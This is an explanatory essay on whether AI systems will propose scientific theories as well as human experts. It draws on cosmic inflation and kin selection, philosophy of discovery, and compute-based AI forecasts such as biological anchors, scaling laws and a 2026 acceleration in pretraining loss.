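# Whether AI Will Propose Scientific Theories as Well as Human Experts

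## What theory generation is and what matching experts would mean

Scientific theories explain why we observe what we do, and until recently only people proposed them. Researchers now use artificial intelligence (AI) in many stages of their work, and some expect AI systems to take over proposing theories too. The forecasting question is whether these systems will propose new theories as well as human experts do, in fields as different as cosmology and evolutionary biology. Much of the disagreement is about what the terms mean. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in April 2025 that top scientists credited two of its new models with useful novel ideas. In reply, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) warned that experts may struggle to agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI.

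Most of the systems in question are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network trained to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and reason. An agent is an LLM with tools, such as search and code, that works through many steps by itself. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and many forecasts of AI progress start from its growth.

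### Two theories

A scientific theory is a connected set of claims that explains a range of observations and implies others that scientists can test. Cosmic inflation is an example from physics. By the late 1970s cosmologists had good evidence that the universe had expanded from a hot, dense state, but the standard account had to assume a very peculiar starting point. Alan Guth's *The Inflationary Universe* (1980) described two puzzles about that starting point. The first, the horizon problem, is that the universe looks much the same in every direction, even though at a temperature of 10¹⁷ GeV (a unit of particle energy) the part now visible consisted of at least 10⁸³ regions that light had not had time to travel between, so nothing could have evened them out. The second, the flatness problem, is that the universe's density is close to the critical value that divides open from closed geometries,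 though any departure from that value grows with time. For the universe to last ten billion years, its initial expansion rate had to be right to one part in 10⁵⁵.

Guth proposed that the early universe cooled far below the temperature at which its matter should have changed phase, much as pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. Space in that state has a constant energy density, which makes it expand exponentially under Einstein's equations. Expansion by a factor of about 10²⁸ solves both puzzles. A patch small enough for light to have crossed it grows larger than the region we can now see, and its curvature stretches out until space looks flat.

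This version failed because the phase change would have ended in randomly scattered bubbles and left the universe far too lumpy. Guth acknowledged "unacceptable consequences" in his abstract. *On the Present Status of Inflationary Cosmology* (Kallosh and Linde, 2025) describes how the theory was repaired. In Linde's "chaotic" version, a field rolls slowly down a gentle slope of potential energy, with the expansion acting as friction, and the theory no longer needs supercooling or an initial state of equilibrium.

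Inflation also makes predictions beyond the puzzles it was proposed to solve. It stretches quantum fluctuations into the slight density differences from which galaxies later grew. These differences should be almost equally strong at every scale, closely follow a bell curve ("Gaussian"), and affect matter and radiation in step ("adiabatic"). The spectral index measures how their strength varies with scale, and equals 1 if it doesn't vary. Most versions of inflation predict a value close to, but not exactly, 1, and the Planck satellite's 2018 data gave 0.9651 ± 0.0044.

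W. D. Hamilton developed his theory of kin selection because almost no existing mathematical model of natural selection could account for traits that on average harm their bearers, even though animals make sacrifices for one another. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964), he counted the copies of a gene that relatives carry. A full sibling has a one-half chance of carrying a copy by common descent, a half-sibling one-quarter and a cousin one-eighth. He defined "inclusive fitness" as an individual's own reproductive success, leaving out the help and harm it gets from neighbours, plus its effects on the success of relatives, each weighted by that fraction.

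As *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* states the resulting condition, selection favours a gene for a social behaviour if rb > c, where c is the fitness the acting individual loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains and r is their relatedness. Suppose a bird raises one fewer surviving chick because it helps its full sibling, which raises three more. Then rb is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the c of 1, and the gene spreads. If the recipient is a half-sibling, rb is only 0.75 and the gene declines. If the recipient is a cousin, the gene spreads only if the cousin raises more than eight extra chicks.

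On its own, rb > c is only a formula, but Hamilton's companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, applied the same reasoning to grooming in monkeys, alarm signals in birds and rabbits, and the lifespans of moths. A camouflaged moth that has finished breeding endangers its relatives by staying alive, because a predator that finds it gets better at finding them. If the moth has warning colours, its survival protects its relatives, because predators that encounter it learn to avoid them. Camouflaged species should therefore die soon after breeding, while those with warning colours should live on, and a 1963 study of saturniid moths had already found this pattern.

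### What falls short of a theory

Theory generation means proposing a theory. Several other kinds of scientific result can be as valuable, and reports of AI discoveries often concern one of these:

- A hypothesis is a single testable claim, which may or may not belong to a theory. Hamilton added a separate conjecture about social evolution in the Hymenoptera (ants, bees and wasps), and conceded that some of the evidence ran against it. Biologists could drop that conjecture and keep the theory.
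- An empirical law states a regularity without explaining it. Kepler's third law ties a planet's orbital period to its distance from the Sun; a program called BACON recovered it from data around 1980.
- A calculation works out what an existing theory implies. Viatcheslav Mukhanov and Gennady Chibisov did this when they derived the pattern of fluctuations from an early model of inflation by Alexei Starobinsky.
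- A design is a thing or procedure that does a job, such as a better rule for packing items into bins.
- A new object is something that nobody had observed before. Pulsars, which astronomers first detected in 1967, needed a theory to explain them and did not supply one.

The line between proposing a theory and calculating its consequences is not sharp. Mukhanov and Chibisov's calculation gave inflation much of its testable content, so one could fairly count it as part of building the theory. Still, a system that only calculates, however well, has not shown that it could have proposed inflation.

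### Discovery and justification

Philosophers distinguish how someone comes to think of a theory, the "context of discovery", from the reasons for believing it, the "context of justification". The terms go back to Hans Reichenbach's work in the 1930s, but the idea is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* quotes William Whewell, who wrote in 1840 that discovery starts with a "happy thought" whose origin nobody can trace.

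Karl Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, made the sharpest distinction between having an idea and testing it. He considered how an idea occurs to someone a question for psychology, since there is "no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas". Logic applies once someone has stated the idea, and Popper listed four ways to test it. Scientists can check whether the theory's conclusions are consistent with one another, whether the theory makes an empirical claim or is true by definition, whether it would be an advance on existing theories if it survived testing, and whether its predictions hold up in experiments and practical use.

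Popper's denial gave rise to what philosophers call the discovery machine objection, that nobody can write down a procedure that turns data into theories. This is a weaker argument against AI than it sounds, because it applies equally to people, who propose theories without such a procedure. It also gives a theory's origin no bearing on its merit, so a theory from a machine would face the same four tests as one from a physicist. The first three tests need no new data.

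Charles Sanders Peirce, writing before Popper, thought that logic did extend to discovery. He called this kind of reasoning abduction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* describes it, someone observes a surprising fact, sees that it would be expected if a certain explanation were true, and concludes that there is reason to suspect the explanation is true. Guth's argument fits this pattern well. A uniform sky is surprising, but it would be expected if there had been an early burst of exponential expansion.

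Harry Frankfurt identified a problem with this account in 1958. The explanation already appears in the second step, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference starts. Abduction then seems to be a way of choosing which ideas deserve work, and it doesn't explain how people come up with them. Even for choosing ideas it is a loose test, since many explanations may account for the same facts.

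Later philosophers distinguished selective abduction, which picks among known explanations as a doctor does in diagnosis, from creative abduction, which produces a new explanation, as when medical researchers first describe a disease. It is unsettled whether a real boundary separates the two, because a new explanation can differ from familiar ones by small steps. The distinction matters for AI because a system could be excellent at diagnosis without ever producing a theory like inclusive fitness.

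### Whether a discoverer must understand

Some philosophers think that a correct new result is not enough for discovery. Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini, in *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?* (2025), argues that discovery is an achievement that requires competence in the field and reflection on that competence, and that AI does not yet have enough of either. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, call views of this kind "cognitivist". They say cognitivists often also require broad knowledge of the domain, and they argue that discovery needs none of these three capacities.

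Intuition supports the cognitivist view, because competence seems to distinguish scientific discoveries from other finds. In 1974, farmers digging a well in China struck pieces of the Terracotta Army, but few people would say they made a scientific discovery. By contrast, the palaeontologists who in 2004 found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil intermediate between fish and land animals, had spent years searching rocks they chose using their knowledge of geology and evolution.

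Duede and Friedman counter this with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. As a second-year doctoral student in 1967, she noticed a recurring bit of "scruff" on the charts of a new radio telescope. She could not explain it, but she kept collecting data and took it to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. He and others identified a new kind of astronomical object, the pulsar. If discovery required the ability to explain the find, Bell Burnell would not have discovered the pulsar, which Duede and Friedman find absurd. The example is less decisive than they suppose, because Bell Burnell knew her charts well enough to see that this signal was unlike the rest and worth pursuing, and a cognitivist can reasonably call that competence.

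They themselves propose that to discover is to succeed in revealing or bridging an "epistemic gap". Bell Burnell revealed one by finding something that existing knowledge could not accommodate. The *Tiktaalik* team bridged one that biologists had already identified. The farmers did neither, since they came across the figures by accident. This account does not refer to what goes on in the discoverer's mind, so a machine can qualify.

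Duede and Friedman's main example of a machine making a discovery is a system for the bin-packing problem, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. An LLM writes a short program that scores the available bins, a second program runs it and counts the bins it uses, and the best attempts go back to the LLM to build on in the next round. After about a million rounds, the system found a rule that nobody had considered, which packs items tightly but avoids leaving small useless gaps. Duede and Friedman credit the system with the discovery because, they argue, its human designers could not have found the rule alone. Their other example is hypothetical. A future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, produces output that leads to a cure for hair loss.

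In both examples, people had already specified the problem, and in the bin-packing case a program could score every attempt. Neither result is a theory. If Duede and Friedman are right, machines can make discoveries, but it does not follow that they can propose theories.

Another objection is that a discoverer may have to be someone the scientific community trusts, or who can give reasons and answer questions. Duede and Friedman grant that current AI systems usually lack this social standing, but regard this as a contingent fact that may soon change. They also point to Ignaz Semmelweis, who discovered that hand-washing prevented deadly fevers in maternity wards but was ostracised by his colleagues.

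Forecasters can leave open whether a machine deserves credit for a theory, because the question is about the quality of what machines propose. Understanding still matters when a lack of it would make the proposal worse. Guth, for example, saw the bubble problem in his own scenario and said what a repair would have to fix. Whatever one thinks about machine minds, a system that states an attractive idea but cannot work out what would count against it has produced a worse proposal.

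### New to whom, and as good as whom

The psychologist Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Reinventing an idea adds nothing to the field, but it is good evidence of ability. A student who worked out inflation without having heard of it would be a gifted theorist. It is harder to tell whether an LLM has reinvented an idea or recalled it, because its training text may contain the answer. A cutoff test tries to avoid this problem by giving a model only what was known before a discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery. Success would show that the model can produce ideas that are new to it, though not new in history.

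Novelty to the field comes in degrees. J. B. S. Haldane is said to have remarked that he would lay down his life for "two brothers or eight cousins", which is the break-even point of Hamilton's rule. *Where Does Altruism Come From* (London School of Economics, 2015) contrasts this quip with Hamilton's rigorous theory, but Hamilton himself wrote that Haldane's 1955 remarks on saving a drowning child contained essentially his own argument, at least for rare genes, and that Ronald Fisher had foreshadowed the principle in 1930. Hamilton added a general model and the range of facts it covered. Someone judging a machine's theory will often have to decide, as here, how much of it was already in the literature.

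AI would match human experts if it proposed theories as good as those of a specified human group, by a specified measure. Whether it does can depend on the choice of group and measure.

What counts as matching experts depends on which experts are chosen. Most researchers spend most of their time extending and applying existing theories, which Thomas Kuhn called normal science, so a system could match the typical researcher at theory generation without ever producing anything comparable to inflation. Matching leading experts would be much harder, but those experts are difficult to identify in advance. Hamilton, for example, was a graduate student when he developed his theory. Evaluators may also compare a machine's average output with the few human theories that are still remembered. A fair test would compare either the best theories from each group or the average ones.

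Matching a whole community of experts is harder still, because a machine would have to repair and replace theories as well as start them. Guth's version of inflation did not work, and the theory that cosmologists now use came from several people over several years. Kuhn argued that the discovery of oxygen was not a single act either. Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley each isolated the gas, but Priestley did not recognise it as a new one, and Antoine Lavoisier's theory of 1777 still treated it as a "principle of acidity".

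Expert ratings are the quickest measure, and later comparisons of machine and human theories rely on them heavily. A rating can cover Popper's first three tests, but the result depends heavily on what the experts are asked. An expert asked in 1980 whether Guth's scenario was correct should have said no, as Guth himself did, but should have said yes if asked whether it was worth pursuing.

Predictive success is a stricter measure, but it can be misleading for years. Kallosh and Linde recall that in the early 1980s some physicists thought inflation had already been refuted, because observations had not found the fluctuations that seemed necessary for galaxies to form. Dark matter later explained how galaxies could form from smaller fluctuations, which the COBE satellite found. In the mid-1990s, the consensus was that the density of the universe was 0.3 of the critical value, while inflation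 implied almost exactly 1. Dark energy, discovered later, made up the difference, and the current figure is 1 to within about one per cent.

It is also not always clear what counts as a prediction. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) grants that inflation predicted Gaussian and adiabatic fluctuations, but notes that theorists had expected a nearly even spectrum a decade before inflation was proposed, so inflation only recovered it. A general theory can also survive when individual models fail. Recent data disfavour the simplest versions of chaotic inflation, and one combination of measurements moves the spectral index to 0.9743 ± 0.0034, which is in some tension with Starobinsky's model, long a favourite.

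Hamilton's rule, proposed in 1964, has done well by this measure in tests made decades later. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* applied the rule to field measurements and found that birds that help at a relative's nest reduce their own chances of survival, but by less than the benefit weighted by relatedness. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* tested the rule on evolving robots and found that its predictions were accurate even when several of its usual assumptions did not hold.

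Later acceptance is the slowest measure and perhaps the least clear. *Inflation in a nutshell* (2026) calls inflation a leading paradigm for the very early universe. In *Big Mysteries Survey*, Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026) asked 1,675 readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society what best explains the horizon and flatness puzzles. Inflation was chosen by 50.8%, while 10.1% rejected it but had no alternative to offer. In an earlier survey of 85 scientists at a 2024 conference in Copenhagen, 44% chose inflation. Neither poll was a random sample of physicists, but they suggest that if parity required most specialists to agree, inflation might not pass after more than forty years, even though it is one of the best-known theories in modern cosmology.

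Kin selection is in a similar position. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that the most general form of Hamilton's rule holds for every case of natural selection, even those without relatedness, which lets biologists dispute what, if anything, it explains. This resembles Popper's worry about theories that are true by definition. Anyone judging a forecast that comes due within a few years cannot wait for such disputes to end, and will have to rely on expert ratings and on predictions that scientists can check quickly.

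## The argument from growth in computing power

Some forecasts of when AI will match human experts do not start from theories at all. They start from computing power, which has grown steadily for decades and is easy to measure. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. The computing power available for AI grows exponentially.
2. The abilities of AI systems grow with the computing power that goes into them.
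3. Proposing scientific theories is an ability of that kind.
4. So AI will match human experts at theory generation near a date that we can predict from the growth of computing power.

To predict a date, a forecaster also has to know how much computing power is enough. Someone can believe that enough computing power would produce a machine as good at proposing theories as Guth or Hamilton, and still doubt that anyone can say when that will happen.

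### From Moravec to Cotra

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the human brain. He compared the retina's work with the computing that robot vision programs needed for similar tasks, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. His estimate was about 10¹³ operations a second, and he expected a supercomputer of that power by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Ten years later he raised the estimate to about 10¹⁴ and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s.

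The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar method in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), with a higher figure of about 10¹⁶, and predicted human-level AI by 2029. He thought this would take more than fast hardware, and expected neuroscientists to scan the brain in enough detail for engineers to copy its methods. AI has instead advanced through neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text, but Kurzweil kept the 2029 date in his 2024 sequel.

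Ajeya Cotra made this argument in the most detail in 2020, in a 169-page report for the funder Open Philanthropy called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She defined TAI, or "transformative AI", as AI that would speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, her framework treats computing power as a key bottleneck, and so uses the amount people can afford to estimate when TAI will arrive.

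Moravec and Kurzweil had asked how fast a machine must run to match a brain. Cotra asked how much total computation it would take to train one. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ operations. To estimate the requirement for transformative AI, she used several comparisons with biology, which she called "anchors". The lowest was the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, performs about 10²⁴ in all. The highest was the computation performed by the nervous systems of all the animals in evolutionary history. Between them were estimates for training a neural network comparable to a brain, which were higher if the network had to learn tasks that take years rather than seconds.

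Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into a range of possible computing requirements. She then projected how fast spending would rise, chips would get cheaper and algorithms would improve, and estimated the chance that somebody could afford the requirement by a given year. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reported that she put this chance at 10% by 2031. Her median estimate was in the early 2050s.

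Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the method on his blog Cold Takes. He thought it was the best available way to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, though he granted that it had little track record and was less direct than a model of how COVID-19 spreads. He also thought it was better at setting bounds than at picking a year. He reasoned that even some of the most demanding anchors should come within reach this century, so transformative AI probably should too.

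Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach. He distrusted the anchors because brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is little help in estimating how much the other needs. He also expected researchers to find new methods that nobody could predict from a curve of gradual improvement, much as spending more on the methods of 1900 would not have produced an aeroplane.

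### Why the 2020 forecast came out late

Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Her median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, was the 2050s, which no longer seemed plausible to him. Most estimates now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra had moved her own to 2040 by 2022. But Alexander thinks she was right about how the progress would come. AI did improve mainly because companies built enormous data centres, and the improvement was fairly smooth.

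He traces the error mostly to one input, the growth of effective compute, which is the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Cotra's figures implied growth of 3.6-fold a year. John Crox checked a later version of her model against newer data and found 10.7-fold. The forecast for spending and chip prices was close, but algorithms had become about 200% more efficient each year, not the 30% Cotra had assumed.

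Alexander puts the gap the model had to cross at about twelve powers of ten. Crossing it takes nearly 22 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year, but less than 12 if growth is 10.7-fold. When Crox put the corrected numbers into the later model, the result was 2030.

Cotra acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main parts of her model. Her main source covered image-recognition programs, for which researchers by 2019 needed 44 times less computation to match a result from 2012. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be somewhat slower because nobody could optimise for it directly. Later work found that the measured speed of progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where most of the gains have already come, and hard ones.

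The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noticed at the time that this elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, and that some of those were guesses. He was mainly worried about Moore's law, the long-standing trend towards cheaper computing, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model was overconfident because Cotra had used single values for quantities that are uncertain and change over time. Hobbhahn seems to have been right, since the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

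It is harder to say whether Yudkowsky was right. Alexander thinks that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky predicted has appeared, although models improved faster from 2024, when companies began to train them to reason at length before answering. This change in training could also count as the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, because it altered how much ability a company gets from a given amount of training compute, and Cotra's model relied on that relation staying stable. Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come sooner than the 2050s by one route or another, and he seems to be right about that.

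Alexander's verdict depends partly on using a different target from Cotra's. She forecast a tenfold rise in economic growth, which has not happened, and by her definition a date around 2050 could still be correct. Either way, the report is of limited use for predicting theory generation, because AI could propose excellent theories without much effect on the economy, or cause a boom through software and robots that never propose a theory.

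### Why growth in compute is weak evidence

Evidence supports a claim when we would expect it more if the claim were true than if it were false. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update on the evidence, one multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

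Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the claim that AI will match leading theorists by 2035, and then learns that training compute is still growing exponentially. Such growth is very likely if the claim is true, say 95%, but almost as likely if it is false, say 90%, because companies buy chips to sell software and chatbots whether or not those systems ever come up with a theory. The news therefore multiplies the person's odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises their estimate from 30% to 31%.

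If growth had stopped, the same assumptions would give a ratio of 0.05/0.10, or one-half, and their probability would fall from 30% to 18%. So growth in compute may be nearly necessary for parity but still be poor evidence that parity is coming.

A successful cutoff test would be much stronger evidence. One example would be a model trained only on material from before 1980 proposing something like cosmic inflation. If that result had a probability of 50% on the view that AI will soon match leading theorists and 5% otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and a 30% probability for that view would rise to 81%. These probabilities are illustrative, but only quite strange ones would make the growth of data centres as informative as such a theory.

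The ratio also depends on what the doubters believe. Continued growth in computing power is strong evidence against the view that AI will stall because chips will stop improving. But many people who doubt that machines will match theorists have other reasons, such as the lack of any quick way to score a theory. They expected the growth too, so it is little evidence against their view.

Growth matters more to someone who already believes that some amount of training compute would be enough. Suppose they think the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the twelve powers of ten above GPT-3's training compute. If compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or a little over one power of ten, they would give each year about a 9% chance of being the one when it reaches the threshold. Cotra used a similar method to turn uncertainty about a threshold into a probability for each year. But the conclusion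 depends mostly on the belief that the threshold exists and lies in that range, and a chart of rising compute does not support that belief.

### Growth and the speed of the brain

The best-supported premise is that computing power has grown exponentially for a long time, but this does not show that the growth will continue at its recent rate. According to figures Alexander reproduces, the raw computation in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, because chips got cheaper, companies spent more and training runs became longer. Spending cannot keep rising like this for long. A training budget of $1 billion that doubled every year would exceed the present output of the world economy within 17 years.

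Estimates of the brain's computing power differ so much that they are a poor basis for predicting a date. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several methods of estimating it in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy and concluded that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain. The top of that range is ten thousand times the bottom, or 13.3 doublings. If computing power doubles every two years, as people usually state Moore's law, the range covers about 27 years, and a forecaster could cite a respectable estimate for any date within it. Moravec's first figure and Kurzweil's differ by a factor of a thousand, or ten doublings, which would take twenty years at that rate.

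The faster computing power grows, the less this uncertainty matters. If computing power doubles every six months, it crosses the whole range of estimates in less than seven years. Growth of 3.6-fold a year is close to that rate, since it doubles computing power every six and a half months. The usual objection that nobody knows how much the brain computes is therefore somewhat weaker than it was, at least for forecasts about the largest AI companies.

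However, computers have already crossed the range. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations a second in the early 2000s and 10¹⁷ in 2018, and no machine was proposing theories like inflation at either date. A defender can fairly reply that scientists used those computers to simulate weather and nuclear weapons, and hardly anyone was training AI on them. If so, hardware speed alone doesn't determine whether AI can propose such theories, and how people use the hardware matters a great deal. Cotra's switch from speed to training compute was therefore an improvement.

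### What more compute buys

The best evidence that ability grows with compute comes from scaling laws. In pretraining, the first stage of building an LLM, the model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one-half gives 0.69, one-quarter gives 1.39 and certainty gives 0. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over every token (a word or part of a word) in the test text.

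In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power law in compute, the amount of training text and the number of parameters (the values a network adjusts as it learns). The programming podcast CoRecursive uses their graphs to explain why adding more chips worked so well. Companies could forecast how much better a larger model would predict text before they paid for it.

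Some loss will always remain, because nobody can be certain what a person will say they like. For the rest, the reducible loss, a simple version of the law is:

reducible loss = A × C^(−0.05)

Here C is training compute and A is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), a fall of about 11%. A thousand times the compute cuts it by 29%. Halving it takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much, which would take almost eleven years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year and nothing else improves. Exponential growth in compute therefore lowers the reducible loss slowly, and by less each year.

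These percentages may make the gains look smaller than they are. Loss is an average of logarithms, so small improvements per token multiply over a passage. If the average falls by 0.1 per token, a model gives a typical passage of 100 tokens a probability about 22,000 times higher than before. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so a large improvement on the few that require thought, such as the next step of a proof, may change the average only slightly.

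Suppose a program searches for an argument by trying every combination of steps, with ten options at each step. Three steps give a thousand combinations and six give a million, so a computer that is a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. If the path to a theory is thirty steps long, no plausible amount of hardware will find it by trying everything.

Human theorists don't try every combination, and neither do LLMs, which have learned from experience which options are promising. If a system can discard eight of the ten options at each step without losing the right one, a thousandfold gain in speed adds about ten steps, and a search of a trillion combinations reaches about forty steps instead of twelve. Compute may therefore help most indirectly, if training with more of it improves a model's judgement. The search calculation doesn't measure how much judgement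 improves with compute.

### Loss, ability and theories

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks loss is the right measure to watch. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of data. To support this, he published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He also proposed that companies use such figures to set common safety limits.

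Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with a similar curve for his own company's models. But Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. In this stage, models learn much of their skill at solving science problems and writing code.

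OpenAI's own figures show how much the stage after pretraining matters. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the newer model could do far more. He concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

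A comparison across many models gives a less extreme result. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on an index of ability still rose over time, 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If this also holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov thinks is uncertain, lower loss accounts for roughly half of recent progress.

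Even in pretraining, not all progress comes from compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They then measured how much less compute the newer methods and text needed to reach the same score on a set of fairly easy tests. Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, ten thousand times fewer than GPT-3, so the proportions may not hold for large models. If they do, people improved the models largely by choosing better text, and a forecast based only on chips would leave out that improvement.

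None of these numbers measures how well a model can propose theories. A model can lower its average loss by getting better at common patterns in code and prose, so a lower average doesn't show that it has improved at the very rare passages in which somebody explains a puzzle for the first time. There is also no established way to predict particular abilities from loss. When OpenAI published its figures, Yudkowsky wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. If that is true even of programming, which researchers test constantly, forecasters have little hope of predicting the loss at which a model could have come up with kin selection.

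The premise that theory generation is like the abilities that have grown with compute is therefore the weakest part of the argument. It could be true, since theorists use mathematics, knowledge of the literature and the ability to notice what an idea implies, and LLMs have improved at all of these. But reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and a proposed theory may take decades to check. Abilities also do not all improve at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures of progress and found no sign of acceleration in one, an index based on unusual machine-learning problems. Models had only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that progress there did not speed up because companies had not trained models for such conditions. Scientists working on a new theory also often have few attempts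 at a decisive test.

### Adding measured abilities

The case for compute is stronger than this criticism alone suggests. Compute has repeatedly enabled abilities that few people expected, and confident sceptics have often been wrong about what a text predictor could never do. A model trained to guess the next word turned out to be able to translate, write programs and do mathematics. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A proof is not a scientific theory, but many people would have doubted for the same reasons that a machine could produce either. This record should make anyone hesitant to say that more compute will not produce good theories.

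Forecasters now rarely rely on compute alone. They combine it with measurements of what models can do, and the combination is much stronger evidence. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines scores from many tests into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The best score rose from about 147 in April 2025 to about 159 in March 2026. The evaluation organisation METR measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of a later update, puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

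Progress on long research tasks has a higher likelihood ratio than growth in computing power, because someone who thinks AI will never do serious research has less reason to expect it. If generating theories requires something that current methods cannot supply, data centres would still grow, but progress on long research tasks might slow as the tasks came to need more original thought. Suppose the probability of continued rapid progress on these tasks is 80% if AI is on course to match theorists and 40% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and seeing such progress would raise a 30% chance that AI is on course to 46%. That is a substantial increase, but a good theory from a machine would justify a much larger one.

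How well tests predict performance in actual research is still disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from capability scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI observed and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam concludes that real work is messier than the tests. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, a factor of 41 is a delay of only about a year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the popular forecasts implied. If that continues, the gap will widen and the delay will be longer.

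### The acceleration of 2026

Cotra's report made AI seem further away than it is, and so would a forecast based on pretraining loss from 2022 to 2025. Critics of compute-based forecasts usually assume that these forecasts make AI seem closer.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures that Pachocki published. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. A line with a single bend in February 2026 fits the points. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

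A forecaster who extended the old line in January 2026 would have expected the current models to arrive in 2031, and would have been badly wrong by November. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The power law would not have predicted this either, because it implies that loss falls a little less each year when compute grows at a constant exponential rate. A sevenfold acceleration must therefore mean that compute suddenly grew much faster, that OpenAI got more out of it, or that something is wrong with the measurements.

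The measurements could partly explain the bend. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that it might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but mentions that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and the published figures may not correct for this. But that change came in 2024, so it would not by itself explain a bend in 2026. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against training compute instead of dates, to show how much of the fall came from larger training runs, but OpenAI did not publish one.

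A simple and plausible explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Brockman described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than its previous models had used, so it could increase the size of its training runs several times in quick succession. If this explanation is right, the seven-times-faster rate is temporary, and the average from 2022 to the end of 2026 is a better guide to the future than the rate in either half of that period. gw offers it as the baseline against which to judge other explanations.

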